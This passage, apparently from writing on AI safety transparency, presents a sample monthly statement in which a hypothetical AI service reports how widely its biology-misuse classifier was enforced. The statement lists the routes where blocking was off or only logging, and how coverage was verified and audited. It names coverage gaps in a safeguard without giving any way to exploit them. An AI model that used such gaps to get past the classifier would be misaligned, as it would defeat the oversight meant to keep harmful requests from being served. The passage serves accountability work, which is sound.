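Once the example service has fixed most of the gaps in its coverage table, it could publish this statement for November:

> In November 2026, version 4 of our biology classifier ran in blocking mode on 99.2% of our 300 million requests across all routes, including staff and contractors. It was not in blocking mode for the other 2.4 million. Of these, 1,480,000 came from a cloud partner, where the classifier recorded results without blocking on November 1. Another 600,000 came from 14 vetted laboratories that are exempt until March 31, 2027. Contractors sent 297,000 during three days when the classifier was off for them, and we have reviewed those conversations. The remaining 23,000 came through a gap we are still closing, and our auditor has the details. Each day, we sent test requests through every route and compared the classifier's count with billing records.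 Our auditor repeated both checks. These figures do not show how many harmful requests the classifier missed.
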